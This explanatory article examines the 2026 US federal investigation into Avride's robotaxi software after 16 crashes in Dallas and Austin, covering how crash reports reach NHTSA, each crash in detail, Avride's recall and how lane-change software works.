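# The US federal investigation of Avride's robotaxi crashes in Texas

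## Who are Avride and NHTSA, and how do crash reports reach the agency?

Avride is a company in Austin, Texas, that develops self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots. On May 6, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into the software that drives Avride's cars. The agency had received reports of 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. In each one, the software was driving and a trained person was supervising from the driver's seat. The crashes damaged property and led to one alleged minor injury, but no deaths. NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation (ODI) wrote in the *ODI Resume* (2026), the two-page document that opened the case, that the cars' performance "may indicate inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". NHTSA announced the investigation on May 8. On August 20, it received Avride's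 recall of 223 vehicles, a formal notice that their software had a safety defect and that an update would fix it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*.

### From Yandex to Uber

Yandex, the Russian internet company, began developing what is now Avride's technology in 2017, according to The Next Web's *Uber’s robotaxi partner crashed 16 times in four months*. Its Dutch parent, Yandex NV, sold the Russian business in 2024, reorganized what remained and became Nebius. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, launched the new company from Amsterdam with 1,300 employees, $2.5 billion in cash and a mix of businesses that included self-driving cars. Nebius has since focused on AI computing and now presents itself as a cloud company for people who build AI. Avride was still part of the group when Nebius (2026) reported its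 results for the second quarter of 2026, as was TripleTen, an education business.

Jones notes in *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* that Avride first became known for its delivery robots. Its cars reached the public through Uber. In October 2024 the two companies signed a multi-year agreement to provide robots for Uber Eats, the food delivery service, and cars for Uber's ordinary ride-hailing app. The robots came first, and within months they were delivering meals in Austin, Dallas and Jersey City, according to *Uber and Avride launch robotaxi service in Dallas*.

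Between 2015 and 2020, Uber spent billions of dollars on its own self-driving program. One of the program's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber later sold the technology to another developer, Aurora Innovation, and turned to partners that build and take responsibility for the self-driving system while Uber provides the customers. Avride was one of several such partners. By spring 2026, Uber offered autonomous rides in eight cities and wanted to reach 15 by the end of the year, The Next Web reported.

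Uber had also put money into Avride. On October 22, 2025, Nebius' *Avride secures strategic investment and other commitments of up to $375 million* (2025) announced a joint package from Uber and Nebius. The package combined investment with "commercial commitments", and $375 million was the maximum. Later accounts often overstate it as a $375 million investment. Bloomberg Government's *Uber, Nebius to Invest Up to $375 Million in Robotaxi Firm* (2025) reports that, according to an Avride spokesperson, both backers would add capital if Avride reached certain milestones, which the spokesperson did not specify. The money was meant to help expand the fleet to as many as 500 cars.

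Passenger service in Dallas began on December 3, 2025. According to Uber's launch statement (2025), anyone who ordered an UberX, Uber Comfort or Uber Comfort Electric within a nine-square-mile zone that included Downtown, Uptown, Turtle Creek and Deep Ellum might get an Avride car at no extra cost. The app notified riders of the match, and they could switch to a car with a human driver. Riders could also raise their chances of a match in the app's settings. The cars were electric Hyundai Ioniq 5s with Avride's equipment. Uber promised "an on-board specialist" behind the wheel at first and fully driverless rides later. A competitor, Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had said weeks earlier that its robotaxis in Dallas would go driverless, according to Axios' *Uber launches autonomous vehicles in Dallas* (2025).

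The service grew quickly, by Avride's own figures. At the start of June 2026 the company counted more than 60,000 passenger rides and said it had doubled the original service area, which would make it about 18 square miles. Its cars had driven 1.3 million miles autonomously, a million of them since January, as Alvarez (2026), in *Avride achieves 60,000 autonomous Uber rides and doubles service area in Dallas*, reported. That total includes research driving as well as passenger trips. Autonomous Vehicle International reported another expansion in Dallas on September 8. By early November the count stood at more than 100,000 rides and over 2 million autonomous miles, according to Koetsier (2026), in *100,000 robotaxi rides from the company you’ve never heard of*, an interview with Avride's chief commercial officer, Sergei Kirillov. (Kirillov spoke of about nine months of operations, so the conversation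 may date from somewhat before its publication on November 4.)

The fleet hardly grew over the same months. NHTSA estimated it at 200 vehicles in May, the recall covered 223 in August, and Avride reported "200+" in November. That is less than half of the 500 cars the October 2025 package was meant to help pay for. The rise in rides and miles must therefore have come mostly from using the same cars more.

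The operators have stayed too. Alvarez found them still in the driver's seat in June, and in November Avride was planning fully driverless service for 2027. Kirillov told Koetsier that the present deployment is mostly for learning, not profit. A robotaxi with a paid employee at the wheel does not save a driver's wages, and the interview partly covered why the business is not profitable until that employee is gone. Avride, which is looking at ten more markets, therefore has a strong commercial reason to remove the operators. The question behind the federal case is whether its software is ready for that.

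Some press reports have overstated Uber's connection to the crashes. The Next Web wrote that the crashes happened on rides booked through Uber's app, but NHTSA made no such finding. The agency wrote that Avride runs *some* of its vehicles on Uber's platform and that many of the crashes took place in Dallas, where that service operates. Others took place in Austin, where Avride had no Uber passenger service and the city listed the company as testing. The Next Web article also puts quotation marks around a phrase about "excessive assertiveness" that NHTSA did not use in its opening document.

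### Who is driving

Investigators call the technology under investigation an automated driving system, or ADS. The Texas Transportation Code, as summarized by the City of Austin, defines an ADS as hardware and software that can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis without a human intervening or supervising. This task is the moment-to-moment work of steering, braking, accelerating, watching the road and reacting to other road users. An ADS must also respond to its own failures with whatever fallback maneuver the situation requires, such as pulling over if a sensor stops working.

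Driver assistance differs from an ADS, even though the two can feel similar from inside the car. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, is a Level 2 driver assistance system. It can steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, but the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and has to watch the road throughout. An ADS does the driving itself, and any human operator is there as a backup.

The system in Avride's Dallas cars counts as an ADS, even though a human operator supervises it, because its makers designed it to drive without supervision. The operator is a precaution during development, who watches the road and the car and can take the controls if the ADS makes a mistake or signals that it needs help. Engineers call this switch from automated to human driving a disengagement. Uber's "specialist", the "safety monitor" in many news reports and the "employee" in Axios's report all refer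 to this operator.

In each of the 16 crashes, neither the software nor the human operator prevented the collision. When an operator took the wheel and avoided a crash, there was nothing to report, so crash reports from a supervised fleet may make the software look safer than it would be without an operator.

### How a crash becomes a report

NHTSA is the agency in the US Department of Transportation that sets vehicle safety standards and oversees recalls. Within NHTSA, ODI investigates whether vehicles already on the road have a safety defect.

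ODI learned of Avride's crashes from Avride. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under Standing General Order 2021-01, usually shortened to SGO. The agency has amended the order several times, most recently in June 2025. The Next Web observed that crash reports, rather than a safety standard the cars had to meet before deployment, set off the investigation.

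The order applies to the companies that NHTSA names in it, including carmakers such as Kia and Lucid and developers of self-driving systems such as Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. It covers both ADS and Level 2 driver assistance, with different requirements for each. For reporting, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the agency's guide to the published data. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash because the operator had taken over, or the software had switched itself off, just before the impact.

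The deadline for a report depends on how serious the crash was. Before the 2025 amendment, the deadlines were one day, five days or up to about 45 days. The amended order has no one-day deadline; companies now report the more serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or goes to the hospital, within five days and include lesser ADS crashes in a monthly report. The monthly report is due around the middle of the following month, so a company may report a minor crash up to about 45 days after it happens.

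NHTSA then publishes the reports in batches, which adds to the delay. In 2025, it released those received through January 15 on February 18. On that timetable, a minor collision on December 1 would become public about eleven weeks later. Most of Avride's crashes were minor, so they fall under this slower schedule.

Counting rows in the spreadsheet can overstate the number of crashes, because companies can revise their reports and more than one company may have to report the same crash. Each report has an identification number, and each revision gets a new version number. In its opening document on Avride, NHTSA listed 18 entries for 16 crashes because one crash, number 31101-13612, appears in versions 1, 2 and 3. Two companies may both have to report a crash when, for instance, one makes the system and the other operates the car.

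Parts of a report may also be missing from the public file. Under the 2025 amendment, a company can claim business confidentiality for three fields: the version of the automation feature, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions its makers designed the system for), and the narrative, which is the company's written account of what happened. NHTSA then publishes a notice of redaction in place of the text, but cautions that the notice does not mean it has ruled on the claim. The agency itself removes details that could identify people, including the last six characters of the vehicle identification number. It gives each car a substitute code so that readers can tell whether the same vehicle has crashed before.

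Redacting the software version may hinder outside analysis more than the other redactions do. Developers update their software often, and a company with a series of crashes will usually say it has since fixed the cause. Avride has similarly said publicly that it put technical and operational measures in place after the incidents. Outsiders can't check such a claim against later crashes without knowing which version a car was running.

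### What the reports leave out

Even a complete report is a company's account of its own accident, and NHTSA warns that the data may be incomplete or unverified. To reflect this, the agency renamed the field for the worst injury "Highest Injury Severity Alleged" in 2023. For the same reason, it refers to one "alleged" minor injury in the Avride case. ODI staff also reviewed video of all 16 Avride crashes before opening the investigation, so the description of cars changing lanes into other vehicles is not based only on Avride's reports.

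The reports do not assign fault, and a crash counts the same whether a robotaxi merges into a van or another driver hits the robotaxi. Avride's 16 crashes include both kinds. Jones reported that in some of them, other drivers turned into the robotaxis. The software may still have contributed to those crashes, since one of ODI's concerns is whether the cars slow down for vehicles entering their lane. The total does not show how many of the 16 crashes a careful human driver would have avoided.

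The reports also do not give the distance a fleet has driven. NHTSA describes its summary data as "not normalized", meaning that the crash counts are not adjusted for miles driven or number of vehicles. The only mileage in a report is the odometer reading of the car that crashed. These readings cannot be used to work out a fleet's mileage, because they can include miles driven by a human and they leave out cars that never crashed. Calculating a rate from the 16 crashes therefore requires mileage figures from Avride, which has given round numbers on LinkedIn and in interviews.

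Crash reports are also hard to compare between companies because some companies know more about their own crashes than others. A company whose cars send back video and sensor data will learn of nearly every bump, while one whose cars send nothing may learn only of the crashes that someone tells it about. The first company then files more reports and looks worse.

This last weakness came up when NHTSA proposed in 2026 to extend and modify the data collection behind the order. Consumer Reports (2026), the nonprofit that tests and rates products, submitted comments on May 4, two days before ODI opened the Avride case. It supported continuing the reports for another three years and cited its January 2026 survey of 2,228 US adults, 89% of whom said companies should have to tell regulators about collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles. It also asked for two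 changes.

The first concerned the word "notice". A company has to report a crash only once it has received notice of the facts, and Consumer Reports argued that this rewards companies for not looking. It cited two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, which had been examined by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates major transport accidents. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up the data link to send crash information. It learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks after it happened, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the board's investigators called. Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to make clear that a company able to receive data from its vehicles, or to monitor them, must find and report their crashes.

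The second change concerned confidentiality. Consumer Reports accepted that some technical specifications are real trade secrets, but argued that details of a crash on a public road, above all the narrative, should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". This matters more for Avride than the dispute over notice, because the company has an employee in every car and is very unlikely to miss a collision. Avride says it reports every one, but what the public can learn about each crash still depends largely on how much the company writes in the narrative and how much of it the company leaves public.

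## What happened in the 16 crashes?

Avride's written accounts of all 16 crashes are public. They omit exact dates and street names but describe the car's movement, the point of contact and any damage. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, an online index, reproduces the latest version of each report and is easier to read than NHTSA's spreadsheet.

NHTSA's opening résumé lists the crashes by report number and describes three areas of concern: how the cars change lanes, how they respond to vehicles in or entering the lane ahead, and how they respond to stationary objects that partly block the lane. The agency wrote that each crash involved at least one of these behaviors, but it did not specify which. The table matches crashes to behaviors based on Avride's accounts, and it separates vehicles already in the lane from vehicles entering it. It gives the last five digits of each report number;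 the full numbers all begin with 31101.

| Behavior | Report | Month and city | Avride car's speed | What the Avride car was doing | Collision | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 13616 | December 2025, Dallas | 20 mph | Moving left around a parked pickup | Hit a van | Both vehicles |
| Changing lanes | 13624 | December 2025, Dallas | 7 mph | Moving into the right lane | Hit a heavy truck | Avride car only |
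| Changing lanes | 14150 | February 2026, Dallas | 2 mph | Moving into the left lane in slow traffic | Hit a pickup | Minor, both vehicles |
| Vehicle in the lane ahead | 13625 | December 2025, Austin | 4 mph | Moving off at a green light | Hit the rear of a tow truck | Both vehicles |
| Vehicle in the lane ahead | 14066 | January 2026, Austin | 3 mph | Following a pickup at an intersection | Hit the rear of the pickup | None to the Avride car |
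| Vehicle in the lane ahead | 14070 | January 2026, Austin | 7 mph | Starting a left turn behind a pickup | Hit the rear of the pickup | Minor, both vehicles |
| Vehicle entering the lane | 14148 | February 2026, Dallas | 30 mph | Going straight | SUV came through a stop sign | Minor, both vehicles |
| Vehicle entering the lane | 14166 | February 2026, Dallas | 3 mph | Pulling away with a passenger | SUV cut across to park | Both vehicles |
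| Vehicle entering the lane | 14235 | February 2026, Austin | 20 mph | Going straight | SUV turned left across its lane | Both vehicles |
| Vehicle entering the lane | 14200 | March 2026, Dallas | 5 mph | Pulling away without passengers | Overtaking SUV cut back in | Both vehicles; Avride car towed |
| Vehicle entering the lane | 14286 | March 2026, Austin | 22 mph | Going straight | SUV came out of a parking lot | Both vehicles; Avride car towed |
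| Vehicle entering the lane | 14328 | March 2026, Dallas | 27 mph | Going straight | SUV crossed lanes to turn left | Both vehicles towed |
| Vehicle entering the lane | 14509 | March 2026, Dallas | 19 mph | Going straight | SUV turned right through a stop sign | Both vehicles towed |
| Vehicle entering the lane | 14653 | March 2026, Dallas | 24 mph | Going straight | Car turned right across its lane | Both vehicles |
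| Stationary object | 13612 | December 2025, Dallas | 14 mph | Passing a parked pickup | Hit the pickup's open door | Minor, both vehicles |
| Stationary object | 13621 | December 2025, Dallas | 17 mph | Going straight | Hit a dumpster | Avride car only |

Eleven of the crashes happened in Dallas and five in Austin. In eight of them, another vehicle came into the Avride car's path. In the other eight, the Avride car hit a vehicle in the next lane (three crashes), a vehicle ahead of it (three) or a stationary object (two). A few crashes could fit more than one group. For instance, the car that hit the van was changing lanes because a parked pickup was blocking its lane.

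Avride recorded clear skies for 15 of the crashes and partly cloudy skies for the other, so bad weather does not explain them. Fourteen took place between 7:30 a.m. and 5 p.m. The company also marked all 16 as within the system's operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which it expected the software to work.

The substitute codes in the reports point to 14 different cars, so a single faulty car does not explain the 16 crashes. Two cars crashed twice. One hit a dumpster in Dallas in December and a pickup in Austin in January. The other hit a heavy truck in December and collided with an SUV in March.

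The reports do not identify which software release each car was running. Avride disclosed the version of its automation feature but entered "v1.0" for all 16 crashes. It released at least three software updates during the months when the crashes occurred, according to its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026).

### Changing lanes

The collision with the van happened late one morning in December. According to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13616* (2026), the Avride car was traveling east in the right lane at 20 mph when it came to a pickup parked in that lane. The van was traveling in the same direction in the left lane. As the Avride car began to move left, its left side hit the van's right side. Both vehicles were damaged and pulled over, and nobody reported an injury.

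Avride does not say the van's driver made any mistake. The van was in its own lane and alongside the Avride car when their sides touched. When a lane is blocked and there is traffic alongside, drivers ordinarily slow down or stop behind the obstacle until there is a gap. In its account, Avride doesn't explain why its car moved over instead.

In the other two lane-change crashes, a front corner of the Avride car hit a rear corner of the other vehicle. The heavy truck was going straight in the right lane when the Avride car tried to move into that lane at 7 mph, according to *Report 31101-13624* (2026). The truck had no reported damage. The February crash happened in slow traffic, at 2 mph. Avride wrote in *Report 31101-14150* (2026) that a pickup in the left lane drew alongside and "mostly past" as the Avride car began to change lanes. Waiting briefly for the pickup to clear would probably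 have prevented the contact.

Other companies' self-driving cars have rarely had crashes like these. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) analyzed 1,493 crashes reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to June 2025. Of these, 303 were sideswipes or similar angled collisions between vehicles going the same way, and the other vehicle struck the automated one in 94% of them. When an operator was on board and the ADS was driving at impact, the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle in one case and was struck in 29.

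By Avride's descriptions, its cars hit the other vehicle in all three of its lane-change crashes, which happened within about three months. That is a high number for one small fleet when the whole industry had one such crash in four years, even though the counts can't be compared as crash rates. ODI selected Avride's crashes because of how the cars drove, and Wiacek did not adjust the counts for miles.

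### Stationary objects

No other driver was involved in the dumpster crash. Shortly before noon one day in December, an Avride car was going south at 17 mph in Dallas when its right side hit the left side of a dumpster on the right side of the road, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13621* (2026). The car was damaged, and nobody reported an injury. Avride's account doesn't include how far the dumpster stuck out into the lane or whether the car slowed or steered before hitting it.

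The second object was the door of a parked pickup. At 5:11 p.m. on another December day in Dallas, an Avride car going southeast at 14 mph approached the pickup, which was at the right curb with both doors open. As the car passed, its right side hit the front left door, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13612* (2026). The car then pulled over. Both vehicles had minor damage.

According to Avride, the doors were already open as the car approached, so they were obstacles like the dumpster. Avride does not describe anyone opening a door into the car's path, which can leave a driver no time to react.

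In both crashes, the side of the Avride car hit the object, which suggests that the car passed too close rather than driving straight into it. Avride's accounts are consistent with the software either failing to detect the object or detecting it and misjudging the gap.

Hitting stationary objects is a more familiar failure for self-driving cars than changing lanes into a van. Wiacek counted 144 crashes in which an automated vehicle drove forward into something with no other moving vehicle involved. In 111 of them, the vehicle hit something in a category made up of stationary objects and "other".

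### The injury claim

The pickup-door crash is also the source of the one alleged injury that NHTSA counted when it opened its investigation on May 6, 2026. According to Avride, nobody at the scene showed signs of injury or asked for medical attention. On January 16, 2026, the insurer of what Avride calls "the other party" reported an injury to the company. Avride then revised its report to list the worst alleged injury as minor, without hospitalization.

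Later in May, Avride revised the report again. It wrote that it had followed up on the insurance claim but had received no information or documents about the injury. The other party and their representatives had stopped communicating as of May 8, the day NHTSA announced the investigation. Avride therefore changed the entry back to property damage with no injury reported. This change appears in the fifth version of the report, two versions after the one ODI had in early May.

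On May 12, Jones reported as fact that the crash had caused a minor injury. The Autopian's *This Autonomous Vehicle Firm is Being Investigated For Crashes With Safety Drivers* correctly called it an allegation, but could not establish whether the person was an Uber passenger, an operator or someone outside the car. Avride's later account suggests the person was on the pickup's side, but doesn't identify them or describe the injury.

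Someone may have been hurt even though the claim was withdrawn. A person with a minor injury may drop a claim because it is not worth the trouble, and Avride, which changed the entry, has an interest in a clean record. But an insurance claim that arrives weeks after a low-speed scrape, with no supporting documents, is weak evidence of an injury. It is also debatable whether Avride should have changed the entry, since the field records the worst injury *alleged*, and someone did allege one. Avride did at least keep the claim's history in its account.

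### Vehicles in the lane ahead

All three crashes in which an Avride car ran into the back of another vehicle happened in Austin, at 7 mph or less. In the first, in December, a tow truck moved from the right lane into the space in front of an Avride car stopped at a red light. When the light turned green, both vehicles started slowly into the intersection, and then the tow truck stopped abruptly. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13625* (2026) records that the Avride operator braked, but the car hit the truck at 4 mph. None of the other 15 crash accounts mentions an operator braking or steering.

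In January, another Avride car was following a pickup that was trying to turn left at an intersection. The pickup stopped and the car hit it at 3 mph, according to *Report 31101-14066* (2026). Avride wrote that the pickup's stop "resulted in" the contact. But a vehicle waiting to turn left often has to stop, and the driver behind is expected to leave room for it.

In the third crash, also in January, an Avride car and the pickup ahead of it were starting a left turn from a traffic light when a bus in the right lane turned left too, against traffic rules. The bus cut off the pickup, which braked hard, and the Avride car hit the pickup at 7 mph, according to *Report 31101-14070* (2026). The bus driver's error explains why the pickup braked, but not why the Avride car was too close, or responded too slowly, to stop in time.

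The low speeds make these crashes harder to excuse. If a car on dry pavement can brake at 0.7 g, or 70% of the acceleration of gravity, its braking distance is a little over two feet from 7 mph and about five inches from 3 mph. Most of the distance a slow car needs to stop is what it covers before the brakes take hold, which at 7 mph is about ten feet for every second of delay. These figures are rough because the cars may have been going faster before they began to brake, but they suggest that a slightly larger gap or a slightly earlier response would have prevented the crashes.

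Rear-end crashes are the most common type for self-driving cars, but the automated car is usually the one in front. In Wiacek's data, the other vehicle struck the automated car in 97% of 446 rear-end crashes. The automated car was never the striking vehicle in the 156 that occurred with an operator on board and the ADS driving at impact. In at least two of Avride's three crashes, the automated car appears to have struck the other vehicle under those conditions. The tow truck crash might not count, because the operator braked and the ADS may not have been driving at impact.

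### Vehicles entering the lane

The remaining eight crashes began when another driver moved into the Avride car's path. In one of them, at 7:31 a.m. on a February day in Dallas, an Avride car in autonomous mode was waiting in the far right lane for its passenger. After the passenger got in, the car began to move forward. An SUV next to it in the left lane then started to cross two lanes at once to park, and its right rear hit the Avride car's left front, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14166* (2026). Both vehicles were damaged, and nobody reported an injury.

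The Avride car was moving at 3 mph and could have stopped almost immediately. The point of contact suggests that most of the SUV was already ahead of it. A cautious driver pulling away from a stop would probably have watched the SUV and let it go first. But stopping might not have helped if the SUV was swinging sideways into the Avride car's front corner. It isn't clear from Avride's account which vehicle moved into the other.

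Avride mentions robotaxi passengers in only one other of the 16 crashes, a similar one in March. The car was waiting for a group in a construction zone in Dallas, where cones separated traffic going in opposite directions. The group was too large for the car, so it left without them. As it pulled away, an SUV moved into the opposing lane to pass it, met oncoming traffic and cut back. The SUV's right rear hit the front left of the Avride car, which was going 5 mph and needed a tow, according to *Report 31101-14200* (2026).

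Here the SUV driver took an obvious risk. But the Avride car was pulling away while the SUV was overtaking it, and a human driver who noticed the SUV might have waited for it to pass.

Three other crashes involved SUVs that entered from a side road or a parking lot. In Dallas in February, an SUV entered an intersection without stopping properly at its stop sign. Its front right hit the rear left of an Avride car going 30 mph, the highest speed among the 16, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14148* (2026). This crash looks like some of the weakest evidence against the software. The Avride car was nearly past the SUV when they touched, so braking late could have made the collision worse. Slowing earlier might have prevented it, if there was any sign that the SUV would not stop.

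The two similar crashes in March involved the front of the Avride car. In Austin, an SUV pulled out of a parking lot on the right, and its left front hit the right front of an Avride car going 22 mph, according to *Report 31101-14286* (2026). In Dallas, an SUV ignored a stop sign and turned right into the path of an Avride car going 19 mph. The vehicles hit at the same corners as in Austin, and both vehicles needed a tow, according to *Report 31101-14509* (2026). The March crashes fit ODI's description of vehicles entering the lane ahead better than the February crash does.

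In the last three cases, a driver going the same way turned across the Avride car's lane. Two of these crashes happened as traffic lights turned green. In Austin in February, an SUV was waiting at a red light in the middle lane. When the light changed, an Avride car came up on its left at 20 mph, and the SUV turned left without signaling, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-14235* (2026). In Dallas in March, an Avride car was approaching an intersection in the left lane at 27 mph when an SUV in the right lane tried to turn left across its path. The SUV hit the Avride car's right side, and both vehicles needed a tow, according to *Report 31101-14328* (2026).

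The last of the 16 crashes happened in Dallas in March. An Avride car had just gone through a green light in the right lane at 24 mph when a car beside it on the left made a last-second right turn toward a parking garage, according to *Report 31101-14653* (2026). Both vehicles were damaged.

### Did other drivers cause the crashes?

Avride's main public defense was that "many of the events were precipitated by the actions of other road users." It told The Autopian this in May and added that its cars were mostly traveling at low speeds. It gave Reuters the same response (Shepardson, 2026).

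Avride's own reports support both statements. In all eight crashes in which a vehicle entered the lane, Avride describes a risky or illegal move by that vehicle's driver. The bus that turned against the rules is a ninth case, and the tow truck that stopped abruptly at a green light could be a tenth, although Avride does not explain why the truck stopped. Seven of the cars were going 7 mph or less, and 12 were going 20 mph or less.

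Avride describes no error by anyone else in the remaining six crashes: the three during lane changes, the two with stationary objects and the one involving the pickup that stopped while turning left. These six are the strongest evidence against the software, and they would be a reason for concern even if ODI accepted Avride's explanation of all the others.

The most damaging crashes were among the eight that began with a vehicle entering the lane, which included all four that ended with a tow. The Avride car's average speed was about 19 mph in those eight crashes and about 9 mph in the other eight. The Autopian guessed that the 16 were mostly bumper taps, roadway debris and other small collisions. That description fits the slowest crashes, but not those that left both vehicles unable to drive away.

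ODI's view of the videos does not directly contradict Avride's defense, because ODI was examining whether the cars avoid collisions rather than who is at fault. The subject line of its investigation begins with "conflict avoidance", and the résumé refers to cars "failing to slow for or avoid vehicles entering the lane and path ahead". A driver can have the right of way and still fail at this. Human drivers are expected to brake for someone who runs a stop sign, if they have time, and most do so without thinking about who would be at fault.

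Whether the Avride car could have avoided a crash depends heavily on how much time it had to react. In the crash where another driver turned toward the parking garage, the Avride car was going 24 mph, or about 35 feet per second. Braking at 0.7 g, it would have needed about 27 feet to stop. If the other car began its turn two seconds before the collision, the Avride car had about 70 feet and could have stopped if it started braking within about 1.2 seconds. If the turn began only one second before the collision, it had to start braking within about 0.2 seconds. Few people could react that fast, and even a computer would have trouble because it must first recognize the turn.

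Slowing down without stopping completely might have been enough to let the other driver pass in front. The car might also have had some warning before the turn began. Experienced drivers often ease off when a car in the next lane drifts or slows for no obvious reason, or when they come up beside a line of cars at a light that has just changed. A car that keeps its speed then because it has the right of way depends on everyone else driving well. This may be part of what ODI meant by "inappropriate assertiveness", which the résumé does not define.

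Avride's accounts don't include the times or distances needed to work out whether its software could have avoided a crash. The videos that ODI reviewed would help, but NHTSA had not released them when The Autopian wrote about the case. ODI's reading deserves weight because it has seen the videos, but that reading is preliminary. The agency wrote that the videos show "instances" of each kind of failure, but it has not published a judgment on whether the software could have avoided any particular crash.

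### Crashes outside the 16

Besides the 16 crashes on ODI's list, Avride reported at least six others that took place between December and March, and one of them was worse than any of the 16. At 4:30 p.m. one day in January, a car ran a stop sign in Dallas and hit the right-side doors of an Avride car going 25 mph. The airbags deployed and the Avride car needed a tow. The other driver left the scene. The rider and the operator both alleged minor injuries, and the rider went to the hospital without an ambulance, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13952* (2026).

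Articles that mention a single minor injury therefore describe the 16 crashes on ODI's list, not Avride's whole record. If Avride's withdrawal of the pickup claim stands, no injuries remain on that list. The January crash, which is not on it, has two alleged injuries.

ODI has not explained how it chose the crashes. It did not simply choose the most serious ones, because it left this one out. Nor did it choose every similar crash, since it included the February collision with an SUV that came through a stop sign but not the January collision with a car that did the same.

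Other omissions are equally hard to interpret. In December, a pickup in Dallas changed lanes into an Avride car without damaging either vehicle, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13620* (2026). In March, a car in Dallas improperly changed lanes into an Avride car in an intersection, according to *Report 31101-14651* (2026). Neither crash is on the list. Avride reported the March crash in the same month as the parking garage crash, which ODI included, so late reporting is probably not the reason. Perhaps the videos showed that the software had less chance to avoid these two collisions. If so, ODI's inclusion of similar crashes is slightly stronger evidence that the software could have avoided them, but this is a guess.

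ODI also left out two crashes that seem relevant to its concerns. In December, an Avride car in Austin was entering a turn lane when a car ahead of it moved over and the two collided, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13615* (2026). In March, an Avride car in Dallas drove into a road sign lying in the middle of its lane and had minor damage, according to *Report 31101-14650* (2026). The same Dallas car had hit the heavy truck in December, and it also collided with an SUV at a stop sign in March.

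The sixth omission is easier to understand. In December, an Avride car in Austin was slowing, as the law required, for a school bus that had its stop signals on. An SUV behind it tried to squeeze between the Avride car and the car beside it, and hit the Avride car's right rear, according to Platform Aeronaut's *Report 31101-13619* (2026).

In its recall filing, Avride wrote that NHTSA had opened the investigation "citing 21 incidents" reported between December 2025 and April 2026, and it gave the same number for the incidents covered by the agency's June 26 request for information. But the opening résumé counts 16 crashes and lists only 18 report entries, including repeat versions. The figure of 21 also can't be the total Avride reported in that period, because the 16 crashes and the six others add up to 22. Neither document explains the difference.

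## Why did the driving software steer into other vehicles?

The only official explanation comes from Avride's August 2026 recall report, which NHTSA published. The company wrote that the problem "stems from scenario-dependent constraints" and that the automated driving system (ADS) may execute "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence". Lateral maneuvers are sideways moves such as lane changes, merges and swerves.

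Avride estimated that all 223 recalled cars had the defect, so the fault lay in their shared software and not in a few badly built cars. "Scenario-dependent" implies that the fault appeared only in some traffic situations. "High confidence" suggests that the software's own checks scored the unsafe moves as good ones.

Avride did not describe the scenarios, though, and it left blank the fields for the faulty component's name, description and part number. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Vehicle Movement* (2026), identified the product only as Avride's automated driving system. The word "constraints" could mean either limits on what the software could handle or the planning rules that every path has to satisfy, which may have been too loose in some situations. Avride probably knows more than it has published, since the May statement that Shepardson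 reported mentioned "our findings from each reported incident".

The explanation is also limited to moves toward a vehicle in the next lane, so it fits the three lane-change crashes but not those in which an Avride car hit a stationary object or the vehicle ahead. Most of the 16 crashes have no official cause.

Avride's description of the defect also includes "abrupt steering adjustments in response to a developing traffic conflict", meaning that a car might swerve away from one hazard and toward another vehicle. Avride's accounts of the three crashes mention lane changes but no swerves, although the car that hit the van may have steered late to get around a parked pickup. The swerves may come from the near misses and disengagements that the company also reviewed before the recall.

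### How the software changes lanes

A typical ADS changes lanes in five steps. It detects and tracks the vehicles around it, predicts where they will go, chooses a gap, plans a path into the gap, and keeps checking the plan while the car moves. Some developers now train a single neural network to do most of this at once. Avride's public description of its software fits the step-by-step design, but the description is undated, and the software in the cars that crashed may have differed.

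Avride's cars detect other vehicles with eleven cameras, four radars and five lidars, which measure distance with laser light. According to *Universal driver*, Avride's overview of its technology, the radars detect approaching vehicles up to 300 meters away and measure their speed, while the side lidars have "no blind spots" and detect even small objects within 50 meters. Software combines the measurements and tracks each object's position, speed and direction over time. If this step fails, the software could miss a vehicle or get its position or speed wrong, and every later step would rely on that error.

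Prediction is harder than detection because it concerns things that have not happened yet. Avride uses neural networks trained on its own cars' driving to predict what other road users intend to do. *DriveGPT*, a research project, shows one way such a system can work. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to predict road users' actions one step at a time, with each predicted step feeding into the next. In a prediction failure, unlike a detection failure, the software would have an accurate record of the van and its speed but would wrongly predict that the van was about to slow down.

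Lane changes make this especially difficult because the other driver's behavior depends partly on what the automated car does. In most recordings of human drivers merging, the driver behind makes room, partly because people tend to merge when they have already seen signs that the other driver will let them in. Software that learns from these recordings could instead learn that merging makes other drivers yield. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this kind of error, "causal confusion", among the main challenges for driving systems that learn by imitation. It also lists the "open-loop gap". In training, the system is compared with a fixed recording, so its mistakes don't change what happens next, whereas on the road they do.

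The software then has to decide whether to move into a gap in the next lane or wait. It compares the available space with the space and time the maneuver needs. A failure at this step could come from a minimum distance that is too short, or from a rule that accepts a gap that will exist only if another driver brakes.

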